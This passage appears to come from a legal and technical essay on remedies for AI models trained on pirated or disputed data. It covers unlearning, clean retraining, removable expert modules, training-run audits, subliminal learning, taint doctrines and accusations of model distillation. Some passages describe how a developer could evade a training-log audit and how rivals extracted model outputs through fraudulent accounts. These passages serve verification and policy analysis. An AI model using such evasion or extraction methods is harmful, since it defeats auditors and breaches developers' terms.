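Bogen and colleagues make a different criticism, that people use "unlearning" for two separate aims. One is to remove the effect of certain training data from the weights. The other is to suppress certain outputs, for instance with further training or a filter. Achieving one does not guarantee the other.

They illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but did include people's own photographs, some from places such as Disney World. The model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Removing every official image of a character from a training set might therefore not stop a model from drawing it. Removing everything related to the character, such as all cartoon mice, would go far beyond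 what the copyright owner could demand.

Suppression has the opposite weakness, because a filter leaves the weights unchanged. The filter may also need its own information about a character to recognise and block pictures of it, so even a company that had removed Spider-Man from its image generator might have to keep information about him in its filter.

The right aim of unlearning depends on the legal complaint. If a company used someone's personal data without a legal basis, blocking that person's name in the outputs does not address the complaint. If a chatbot keeps printing a novel, the copyright owner may care more about the outputs than about the training data. Bogen and colleagues point out that in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to stop showing certain search results to users in the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying information. A court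 could treat some complaints about AI models the same way, though a search index is much easier to control than a chatbot.

### What perfect unlearning would achieve in law

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that unlearning could not cure the infringement even if these technical problems were solved. They assume for the sake of argument that unlearning works perfectly on the outputs, so that for every prompt the unlearned model gives each possible answer with the same probability as a model retrained without the disputed works.

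Their argument that infringement is complete at the moment of copying applies to the training as well as the downloads. It is correct for past liability, provided that no defence such as fair use applied. The hypothetical company would owe the same statutory damages for its downloads whether or not it unlearned the books. At most, unlearning might persuade a judge to be more lenient.

A claim against the present model needs a further argument. Utsunomiya and colleagues say that the weights remain an infringing copy after unlearning, because they are a stable file from which someone could still recover the works by technical means. This argument is good against filters, and the Munich court agreed that a copy can exist even if only an expert could extract it, but it is much weaker against unlearning. Under their own assumption, no prompt would get a novel out of the unlearned model more easily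 than out of a model that had never seen it, so an expert would have to find the novel in the weights some other way.

The experiments with Korean show that unlearned data could in principle survive in a model, because two models with nearly identical outputs had different knowledge hidden in their weights. But relearning a language faster is very different from retaining a recoverable copy of a novel. Exact unlearning would leave nothing to recover. Otherwise, whether any text survives is a question of fact to be settled separately for each work.

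Their argument about value has a similar problem. They say that a developer should not keep the value that protected works have added to its weights, and that courts may sometimes need to reach the model itself. But if the unlearned model behaves exactly like a retrained one, it is no more useful than a model the developer could have trained lawfully. The developer would still have the money it had earned from the old model and the time and expense it had saved by not retraining. A court could deal with the first by awarding profits and with the second by ordering a payment or a temporary ban on sales, like the eight-month ban in the curly fries case.

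Utsunomiya and colleagues accept one way of producing a clean model. They advise developers to save checkpoints often and, if a source turns out to be unauthorised, to return to a checkpoint from before its use and continue training on clean data. Like unlearning, this does not undo the original infringement. If the resulting model is still acceptable, the original infringement cannot be what makes a model unlawful today. Their real objection to approximate unlearning must be that it starts from weights the disputed data helped to produce, and that outsiders cannot easily check what it removed.

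That objection would succeed under some rules. An FTC order covering any model developed "in whole or in part" with certain data would, read literally, include an unlearned model, however well the unlearning had worked. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, by contrast, a model that no longer benefits significantly from stolen records would no longer count as infringing goods. Under the EDPB's data protection approach, successful unlearning could help make a model anonymous, and the earlier illegality should then not affect its use. No court appears to have decided whether unlearning satisfies an order to delete a model.

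### Unlearning as a way to comply

Utsunomiya and colleagues cite Marino and colleagues (2025) as a rare example of the contrary view, that unlearning could become useful for complying with regulations despite its present difficulties. Bogen and colleagues are more sceptical, but they think unlearning could in principle be more precise than deleting a whole model and cheaper than retraining it. They advise judges and policymakers to expect imperfect results and to ask whether a developer has made a reasonable effort.

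How much imperfection the law should tolerate is open to argument. Scharrenberg and Sun set out three possible positions for copyright:

- Any output that still reproduces protected expression infringes, and unlearning affects only the choice of remedy.
- Remaining similarities matter only if they are substantial, so a few generic resemblances would be harmless.
- Regulators should give developers credit for reasonable efforts to reduce copying, even if some risk remains.

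The first position fits the ordinary rule that good intentions do not excuse copying. The third position makes more sense when a regulator is choosing a penalty or a court is deciding whether to order a model destroyed. A judge has less reason to order destruction if the developer has removed most of the data's influence, even if the developer still has to pay for the copying that remains.

If the invented company had to stop storing the 300 memorised novels in Germany, it might try to remove them with NPO or Model State Arithmetic. It should then test whether anyone can still extract the novels, including after rounding the weights or training the model further. For a few of the novels, it could train small models with and without the novel to measure how quickly a clean model learns the text. Passing these tests would be good evidence that the weights no longer contain the 300 novels, but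 it would not show that the company had given up what it gained from the other 299,700 books. The tests detect only memorised text, and the model memorised none from those books.

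## Retraining without the data

A developer can train a new model without the disputed data instead of imitating one. The invented company would delete its 300,000 pirated books, start again from random weights and run the same training program on the remaining 99.8% of its text. This would cost about $10 million.

Researchers define the influence of training data by comparison with a model trained without it, so they use retraining as the reference standard. By that definition, a model retrained without the books has none of their influence, and nobody has to search its weights for traces of them.

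The definition assumes that the books did not influence the rest of the text, and that the company would have written the same training program without them. Either assumption could be wrong in practice.

### Other copies of the same works

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how often a model can still complete passages when it is retrained without them. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document. In 151,598 cases it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

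Every surviving passage the researchers looked up had near-copies in the remaining data. Many were boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's standard introduction with a different surname on each page. A stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a removed passage. It cut the survivors to about 1% but also removed 31% of the training data.

Novels contain less boilerplate, but deleting the pirate library does not delete every copy of the famous ones. What a model learns from a lawful copy elsewhere does not come from the pirated one, and an FTC order about particular data would not cover it. A rule about copies would still apply, since it does not depend on their source. To comply with a ban like the one against Suno, the company would have to search its whole corpus for the 300 memorised novels.

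### Text and filters made with the old model

Developers often use one model to prepare data for the next. Suppose the company's old model wrote a million story summaries, and the new model trains on them. Some of what the old model learned from the pirated books could pass into the new one. Removing only the book files would not prevent this, because the summaries would stay in the training data.

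The legal result depends on which rule applies. The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica covered anything the company had made with the data, which, read literally, would include the summaries. A trade secret claim would require the new model to have benefited significantly. A copyright owner would have a claim only if the summaries reproduced protected expression.

Even careful developers find that data left out of the final training can still influence a system. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a medical model whose final training used only the 1,431 permissively licensed articles in a set of 2,657. But the program that selected passages for the model used word counts from all 2,657 articles. The model also started from weights trained on abstracts whose licences the developer had not checked individually. The word counts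 are trivial, but the starting weights could matter if those abstracts are restricted.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, gives another example. The model's developers did not allow leading commercial models to write the answers it trained on. When they audited an earlier version, they found that Claude had rewritten 37 lines in one small set, including some answers, so they left that set out of the released model's data.

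### Settings and know-how

Before a large training run, developers test which data sources help. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a trial model on each candidate dataset and uses the results to choose how much of each to include. If the company had run such trials on its pirated books and learned that fiction helps, it might give more weight to lawfully bought novels in the clean run. The pirated books would then influence the new model through the choice of training data, even though none of their text remained in it.

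A recipe for mixing training data carries very little information. For 30 sources, it is 30 numbers, which at 32 bits each take up as much space as 120 letters. That is too little to hold a novel, so a rule about copies would not apply. The recipe can still improve the whole model, and if it came from stolen records, the EU's trade secrets directive might apply, because its test includes whether the production process benefited.

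The engineers also remember what worked. That knowledge is in neither the weights nor the data, but it can affect the next model just as the recipe can. The directive does not let courts restrict employees' use of experience and skills they honestly acquired in the normal course of their work. Lessons learned from stolen records might not count as honestly acquired, but a court could hardly order engineers to forget them, so a temporary ban on sales would be more practical.

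### Training on openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested whether developers need unlicensed text. They collected eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share. The text came from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, computer code and old books. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, and compared them with other models on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

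| Model | Training tokens | Training text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | Openly licensed | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | Unlicensed | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | Unlicensed | 54.5 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | Openly licensed | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | Unlicensed | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | Unlicensed | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | Unlicensed | 71.3 |

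The Comma models match older models trained on the same number of tokens. They do well on coding and academic knowledge but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because their corpus, the Common Pile, has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. The fairest measure of the lost performance comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8, and one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7.

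Quantity is a bigger problem. After filtering, the Common Pile holds roughly 460 billion tokens, and the larger Comma model was trained on some sources 16 times. The invented company would have to repeat the whole collection about 33 times to reach 15 trillion tokens, a total Apertus reached under its looser standard. The company's task is easier than either project's because it needs to replace only 0.2% of its text.

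Openly licensed text may still infringe copyright, because people sometimes repost a work under a licence they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". They dropped several popular datasets because of it, and they warn that some public domain government documents may quote books still in copyright. Developers also disagree about which licences are safe. The Common Pile includes text under share-alike licences, which require adaptations to carry the same terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch collection that excludes such text on the assumption that a model is an adaptation of its training data.

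### What a filtered model lacks

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of leaving a whole subject out of the training data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. A two-stage version passed those documents to a classifier for a second check, and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on the removed subject, and the researchers saw no decline elsewhere.

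The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. Likewise, a model trained without a pirated book can still quote it if a search tool retrieves the text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed only the medical words and phrases within each document, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Deleting whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power. The model trained without the medical words and phrases scored near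 chance on medical exams and about as well as an ordinary model on other subjects.

Both experiments show that a model trained without certain knowledge lacks it, which is more than most unlearning methods achieve. But they are a poor guide to how much the invented company would lose, because its remaining data would still contain many novels from which a model could learn much the same things. Its clean model might be almost as good as the old one. That would help the company, and also support an argument that the pirated books had added little value.

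### Models built so that data can come out

Retraining would be unnecessary if a developer could keep each source's effect in a separate part of the model. FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, introduced, does this with a mixture of experts, a design in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public data.
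2. Each data owner copies that model and adds a new expert beside the original one.
3. The owner trains only the new expert, and the row of numbers that tells the router when to use it, on its own data. Everything else stays frozen.
4. The developer combines all the experts and their router rows into one model.
5. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router row.

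The remaining weights were never trained on the deleted data, so removal is exact. In a test with public text and three specialised datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, against 36.9 for the public model alone. An ordinary mixture of experts, which doesn't allow this kind of removal, scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo when trained on all the data together. That took twice as much computing power. With the same computing power as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3. In a larger version with eight datasets, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks.

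The 47.8 score includes an optional last step that weakens the guarantee. The developer adjusts the whole router on public documents chosen because they resemble the owners' private data. If one owner's expert is later deleted, the choice of documents still slightly affects the other router rows. Without this step, the model scored 46.7. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found a larger problem when developers teach such a model new skills after its main training. An expert scored only 20.3 on using software tools with the shared layers frozen, compared with 46.4 when they could change. The developers therefore let each expert change the shared layers and averaged the results, so deleting an expert no longer removes all of its data's influence.

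A second approach trains one model on everything but controls which weights each text can change. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some of a model's weights for text they might later want to remove. Training on such text changes only those weights. When the program trains on text the developer wants to keep, it switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

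The researchers used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Training needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance, which would add $600,000 to the invented company's bill. The method also works on unlabelled text, because once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. That could help with stray copies of a pirated novel elsewhere in the corpus, although the researchers tested whole subjects and languages rather than single books.

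Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. One training run produced a model with four removable modules. Removing modules gave results close to those of separate models trained on filtered data, at a fifth of the training cost. But in their tests on real text, the removable data also changed the shared weights about half the time. That is acceptable for restricting dangerous knowledge, which was their purpose, but it would be a weak response to an FTC order covering any model developed "in part" with certain data.

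A company has to choose any of these designs before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead proposes moving chosen knowledge within an existing model into new experts that the developer can remove. This method starts from weights partly shaped by the disputed data and ends with an ordinary unlearning step, so it raises the same doubts as other approximate methods.

### Proving a clean run

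A developer that retrains still has to convince a court or regulator that it left the data out. It can start by depositing hashes of its training files before it retrains. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one letter of the file changes the code, so the developer cannot later pretend that it used other files. But the hashes do not show that it trained on those files alone. An auditor also cannot find pirated books by matching hashes if the developer has stripped out the page numbers.

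A training log is better evidence because an auditor can rerun parts of the training it records. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that the developer first commit to hashes of the whole log, so that the developer cannot rewrite the parts the auditor later picks.

Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, so auditors have to repeat only a sample of it. Suppose the company saved checkpoints that divide its training into 1,000 equal parts. Repeating ten of them would cost about $100,000. If the company had secretly mixed the pirated books evenly through the data, repeating any one part would expose it. If it had put them all in two parts, ten parts chosen at random would have only a 2% chance of including either.

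*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes less compute and could cover every part of a training run. A model briefly predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the text logged just before it, the developer probably trained on something else.

The developer could also cheat before the log begins by starting from weights already trained on the books. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises this problem. Choi and colleagues propose that developers commit in advance to the random seed, a number the program can use to generate its starting weights, so that an auditor can check them. Forged logs remain a risk, though a smaller one than researchers first thought. Even by replaying the whole training run, an auditor would not learn which model wrote the synthetic text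 or why the engineers chose their settings.

Secrecy is the main practical obstacle, since most companies do not want outsiders to see their data or weights. Some developers publish nearly everything. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) commits to releasing checkpoints, code and exact token counts for each source, except for one commercially licensed collection. For that collection, about 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of training, it gives only totals and does not release the text. Paying for data can therefore make it harder to prove publicly that a training run was clean.

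### Retraining, deletion or a licence

Retraining would limit what the invented company loses from a deletion order. Suppose retraining costs $10 million, takes three months and produces a clean model worth $99 million, $1 million less than the old one. If the old model earned $4 million a month, the company would lose $23 million: $10 million in training costs, $12 million in earnings and $1 million in value. If the court let it keep using the old model until the new one was ready, the loss would fall to $11 million.

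Licensing all 300,000 books would cost less than that $11 million only if the price were below about $37 a book. At the $3,000 a book paid in the Anthropic settlement, the company would retrain. Buying ordinary copies would cost far less, but would not include permission to train on them.

Licensing would cost much less than retraining if only the 300 memorised novels were at issue, as they might be in Germany. At $3,000 each, the licences would cost $900,000. The owners could hold out for more, but if they asked for over $37,000 a novel, retraining would be cheaper. The option of retraining therefore limits the hold-out problem that worries Wilf-Townsend. It offers much less protection to a developer whose training run cost $1 billion, because the same 300 owners could each demand more than $3 million before retraining became cheaper.

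## Models derived from a tainted model

Retraining gives the invented company a clean model but doesn't change anything other people have already built from the old one. Suppose the company had published its weights before anyone sued, and 5,000 developers, most of whom had never heard of the pirate library, had made their own versions. Whether the law can reach those models depends partly on what they inherited from the original.

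### What passes from one model to the next

| Kind of descent | What the developer takes from the parent | What the new model can inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Its weights, which the developer trains further | Weights, memorised text and abilities |
| Merging | Its weights, averaged with another model's | A diluted form of the same things |
| Distillation | Its answers, or the probabilities behind them | Behaviour, and any text that the parent writes out |
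| Synthetic data | Texts it wrote, mixed with other training data | The same as distillation, usually in smaller amounts |

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the parent's weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For each large grid of weights W₀, the developer trains two thin grids, B and A, and then runs the model with

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

where r, the rank, sets the size of the thin grids and α sets the strength of the correction. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. All the parent's weights are still there, so a memorised novel probably is too. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, but often not by much, and most of the effect of Banaei and colleagues' inserted documents survived it.

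A developer can also publish only B and A, without distributing a copy of the parent or of the novels in it. Anyone who wants to use the correction then has to get the parent's weights elsewhere.

A simple merger averages the weights of two models, so a weight of 0.80 in one and 0.60 in the other becomes 0.70. Averaging works best on models with a common ancestor. Two fine-tuned versions of the company's model would probably both contain its 300 memorised novels, and so would their average. If only one of the two had been trained on the books, averaging would halve the resulting changes to the weights, and only an extraction test could show whether the merged model still contained any of the novels.

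In distillation, the new model (the student) may start from weights unrelated to those of its parent (the teacher), so it can learn the text of a novel only if the teacher's outputs reveal it. In the experiments with Korean, distillation likewise largely failed to transfer an ability that was hidden in the teacher's weights. A general improvement in writing transfers much more easily because it shows in every answer.

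### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell one copy of a model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, keep 10,000 of the rest, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on them. Then they ask the new copy for its favourite animal.

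In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter student trained this way chose cats in 91.1% of its answers. The original model chose them in 3.1%, and a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose them in 2.9%.

The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Because the student starts from the same weights, training it to produce those numbers also tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal signals, which has a different meaning in another model. Pushing a model called OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with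 the same trait.

Later work suggests that a shared starting model matters a lot but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 0.8 points.

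The effect is also fragile. Nief's team gave a model a hidden preference for wolves, which appeared in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as training. Without those instructions, it appeared in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, although Tang and colleagues observed it under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model.

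These experiments transferred simple preferences, which copyright does not protect, and not protected works such as novels. But they undermine a developer's claim that its synthetic data is clean because a filter found nothing objectionable in it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that even faithful paraphrases of ordinary text could raise a student model's preference for an animal by about 19 points, and suggests that tracking where data came from may work better than inspecting it.

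The effect also has limited legal importance because it requires a common starting model. If that model is the company's own, its descendants already carry its weights, so they are connected to it without a subliminal channel. The channel matters more when the starting model is clean. A company could fine-tune one copy of a lawful open model on stolen records, use it to generate training data, and train a second copy on that data. The second copy would contain no weights from the first but might still take on some of its traits.

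### The fruit of the poisonous tree

American criminal courts have long dealt with benefits gained from an illegal act. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers arrested the men who ran a lumber company, searched its office without authority, and took its papers. A judge ordered the papers returned, but the government had already copied them, and prosecutors used what they had learned to demand the originals. The Supreme Court did not allow this, because returning the papers did not remove the advantage the government had gained. A developer that deletes its pirated files after training is in a similar position, because it still has the model it trained on them.

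Justice Felix Frankfurter later called such evidence "fruit of the poisonous tree". The Court set limits on the idea in *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963). Drug agents broke into James Wah Toy's home without sufficient grounds, and what he said led them to another man, who handed over heroin and implicated Wong Sun. The Court excluded Toy's statements and the heroin from the case against Toy. It allowed the heroin against Wong Sun because the agents had not violated his rights in getting it. It also allowed Wong Sun's confession because, although the agents had arrested him unlawfully, he had gone home and come back days later to talk.

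The Court asked whether the police had obtained the evidence by exploiting their illegal act, and refused to exclude evidence merely because they would not have found it "but for" that act. Wong Sun's confession was admissible because its connection to the unlawful arrest had become too weak, an exception called attenuation. Courts also make exceptions for independent sources and inevitable discovery. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the leading case on inevitable discovery, a suspect led officers to a child's body after improper questioning, but evidence from the body was admissible because about 200 volunteers were already searching towards the place.

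The "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine is an awkward basis for a rule about AI. It limits what evidence the government may use in court, not who may own or use something, and it generally doesn't apply when a private person steals evidence and hands it to the police. Its main justification is that little else deters unlawful searches, but copyright infringers already face damages of up to $150,000 per work.

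### Lawful products of an unlawful step

Intellectual property law deals with this problem in several ways. In copyright cases, courts usually examine the finished product. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own game cartridges work on Sega's console. The finished games contained none of the copied code at issue, and the appeals court held that the copying done during development was fair use.

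Patent law reaches further, because a US patent on a manufacturing process also covers products made with that process, unless later steps materially change the product or it becomes a trivial part of another product. But in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), an appeals court held that this rule covers physical goods, not information, so it did not cover a drug merely identified with a patented screening method. Trade secret law reaches furthest, through head-start injunctions in the US and the infringing-goods rule in Europe.

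Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, warned in a 2017 article, *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, that a strict rule could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. According to *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, his test calls for a court to consider the wrongdoer's state of mind, how easily the owner could enforce its rights against the products that do infringe, and how much the final, lawful product contributes.

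The first point would count against the invented company if it knew it was using a pirate library. The second would too, because an outsider can hardly detect most of the books. But 99.8% of the company's text came from elsewhere, and the model does many things that no novel does, so the third point strongly favours the company. Under Lemley's approach, the company would probably have to pay, but the model would stay in use.

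### Mukherjee and Chang's proposal

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, the article's authors, think this test cannot cope with a long chain of models. Their concern is "copyright laundering". A company trains a model on pirated novels, has it write millions of stories, filters out anything too close to the originals, and trains a second model on the rest. A third model learns from the second. An author would normally have to show that the defendant had access to her book and produced something substantially similar, and by the third model she may be unable to show either. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose a rule about a model's ancestry, which works in five steps:

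1. **Trigger.** A court must first rule that the training of an original model infringed copyright and that no defence excused it.
2. **Derivation.** The copyright owner shows that the defendant's model is "principally derived" from the original. Starting from its weights, merging with it or distilling it would be enough. So would training on its outputs, if they make up a material part of the data. In a model made of separate experts, a court could treat only some of them as derived.
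3. **Presumption.** The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to produce evidence to the contrary. The authors would go further and make the developer prove its case on the balance of probabilities.
4. **Rebuttal.** The developer can show a clean lineage, using hashed lists of its data, licences and a record of its checkpoints. Or it can show that it has purged the taint by retraining from scratch or by unlearning that independent auditors have verified.
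5. **Remedy.** If the developer fails, the court chooses from a ladder. The lower rungs are an injunction against the affected components, a temporary ban to cancel a head start, and royalties or a share of profits. Destruction is for exceptional cases, such as wilful and continuing infringement.

The shift in the burden of proof has a precedent in patent law. If a patent owner shows that a manufacturer probably used its patented process to make a product but cannot find out for certain, the manufacturer may have to prove that it used a different process. Training is just as hard to observe from outside, so the shift is the most persuasive part of the proposal.

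### Fair use and innocent developers

Mukherjee and Chang say that their rule does not affect fair use, because a model whose training was fair never becomes a poisonous tree. The rule is harder to apply to *Bartz*. Judge Alsup held that training was fair use even when the copies came from pirate sites, so the rule would not apply. But a note in the article suggests that a model can fail on "sourcing" alone if its training relied on pirated copies kept in a permanent library. Because the case settled, there is no final judgment on the point. Ross's legal search tool is a clearer example of a poisonous tree, since an appeals court has upheld the ruling against it.

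The claim that this is only a rule of evidence has a deeper problem. Under ordinary copyright law, a developer wins if its model contains none of the owner's expression and the developer copied none in building it. Under the proposal, that developer could still lose because of the models its own was derived from. This looks like a new right over descendant models, which Congress could create but a judge would struggle to derive from the existing statute.

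The two ways of rebutting the presumption also do little to help people who fine-tune models. Suppose one of the 5,000 developers is a small firm that spent $20,000 adapting the company's model for hospitals. It cannot show a clean lineage, because it started from the tainted weights. A curative rebuild would cost $10 million, and nobody can yet give a general guarantee that approximate unlearning has worked, so the firm has no practical way to rebut the presumption. It could still contest the original infringement, because an earlier judgment against the company would not bind a firm that took no part in the case, but it would have to do so at its own expense.

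Mukherjee and Chang answer that judges could consider good faith and reliance and choose a milder remedy. Judges would have good reason to do so, since an injunction could close the business. If the firm earned $1 million from its model and a court instead awarded the books' 0.2% share, the owners would receive $2,000 in total, or less than a cent a book. Mukherjee and Chang also argue that clear rules would push developers towards licensed data, as the end of Napster helped licensed music services grow. That may be right for companies planning their next model, but the rules would come too late to help people who have already built on an old one.

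Existing law could still be expensive for the firm. If the weights contain 300 novels and a court treats the weights as copies of them, the firm copied all 300 when it downloaded the model. American law lets a judge reduce statutory damages to $200 a work for an infringer that had no reason to suspect infringement. If every novel qualifies, the firm would owe $60,000. If 5,000 developers each owed that amount, the total would be $300 million, three times what the company's model was worth. The firm might have a fair use defence, but innocence alone would not be a defence.

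Other areas of law treat derived models differently. An FTC deletion order binds the company named in it. In Europe, a deployer has to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The rule that nobody can pass on good title to stolen goods probably doesn't apply to model weights.

### Distilling a rival's model

AI companies themselves have begun to claim that competitors' models derive from theirs. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. It repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, and Mahmood described the memo in testimony to that committee. Also in February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused operators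 linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

If those responses averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 28 billion tokens, about the size of the invented company's pirate library. They could still affect the finished model much more than the library does, because developers use such responses to teach specific skills.

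In September, the US government supported the accusations in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named those four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of their strategy. They said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Part of the account cannot be right as written. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they say it used include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1, one of the two models DeepSeek supposedly trained with them, was released even earlier, in January. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy, but the advisory is weak evidence that any particular model was derived from another.

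*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique itself is legitimate but objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits over training on other people's work without permission.

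Those terms may be hard to enforce. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's weights or outputs, so there may be nothing to license. Federal copyright law may also override a contract that tries to create similar protection under state law, and they think clauses against competition are especially vulnerable. When they wrote, no model developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or an injunction. Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads a distilled model's weights usually has no agreement with the developer of the teacher model.

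Trade secret law offers a better argument where a company hides the reasoning that its models write before answering. The US agencies say that Chinese firms have extracted such reasoning, and American law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, so the false accounts could support a claim. The answers themselves are hardly secret, because the company gives them to millions of customers, and learning from a product by studying it is lawful. The claim would also have to overcome the objection that the hidden reasoning came out of a product on public sale. If it succeeded, and the reasoning had significantly improved the student, the European rule on infringing goods might make selling the student unlawful for anyone who knew how the reasoning was obtained. Center for Data Innovation (2026) considers the American statutes on trade secrets and computer fraud unlikely to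 be enough against large state-backed campaigns.

Under Mukherjee and Chang's rule, the people who wrote the original books could also bring claims. If a court held that an American developer had infringed copyright by training its model, a Chinese model distilled from it would also be presumptively tainted. The developer could then be accusing a rival of taking value that the court had said the developer should never have had.

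### Official action

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in April 2026, would require the government to assess foreign extraction of American closed models and publish a list of those responsible. It would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it (FDD Action, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*). The White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

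Congress had apparently not passed the bill by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging it to do so. A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

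Placing a company on the Entity List would punish the company but would not make its models unlawful. If Moonshot were listed, Americans would face restrictions on what they may export to it, but the listing would not by itself forbid anyone to run a copy of Kimi-K3 they already had. Financial sanctions could go further by barring business with the company, including business involving models it had trained without distillation.
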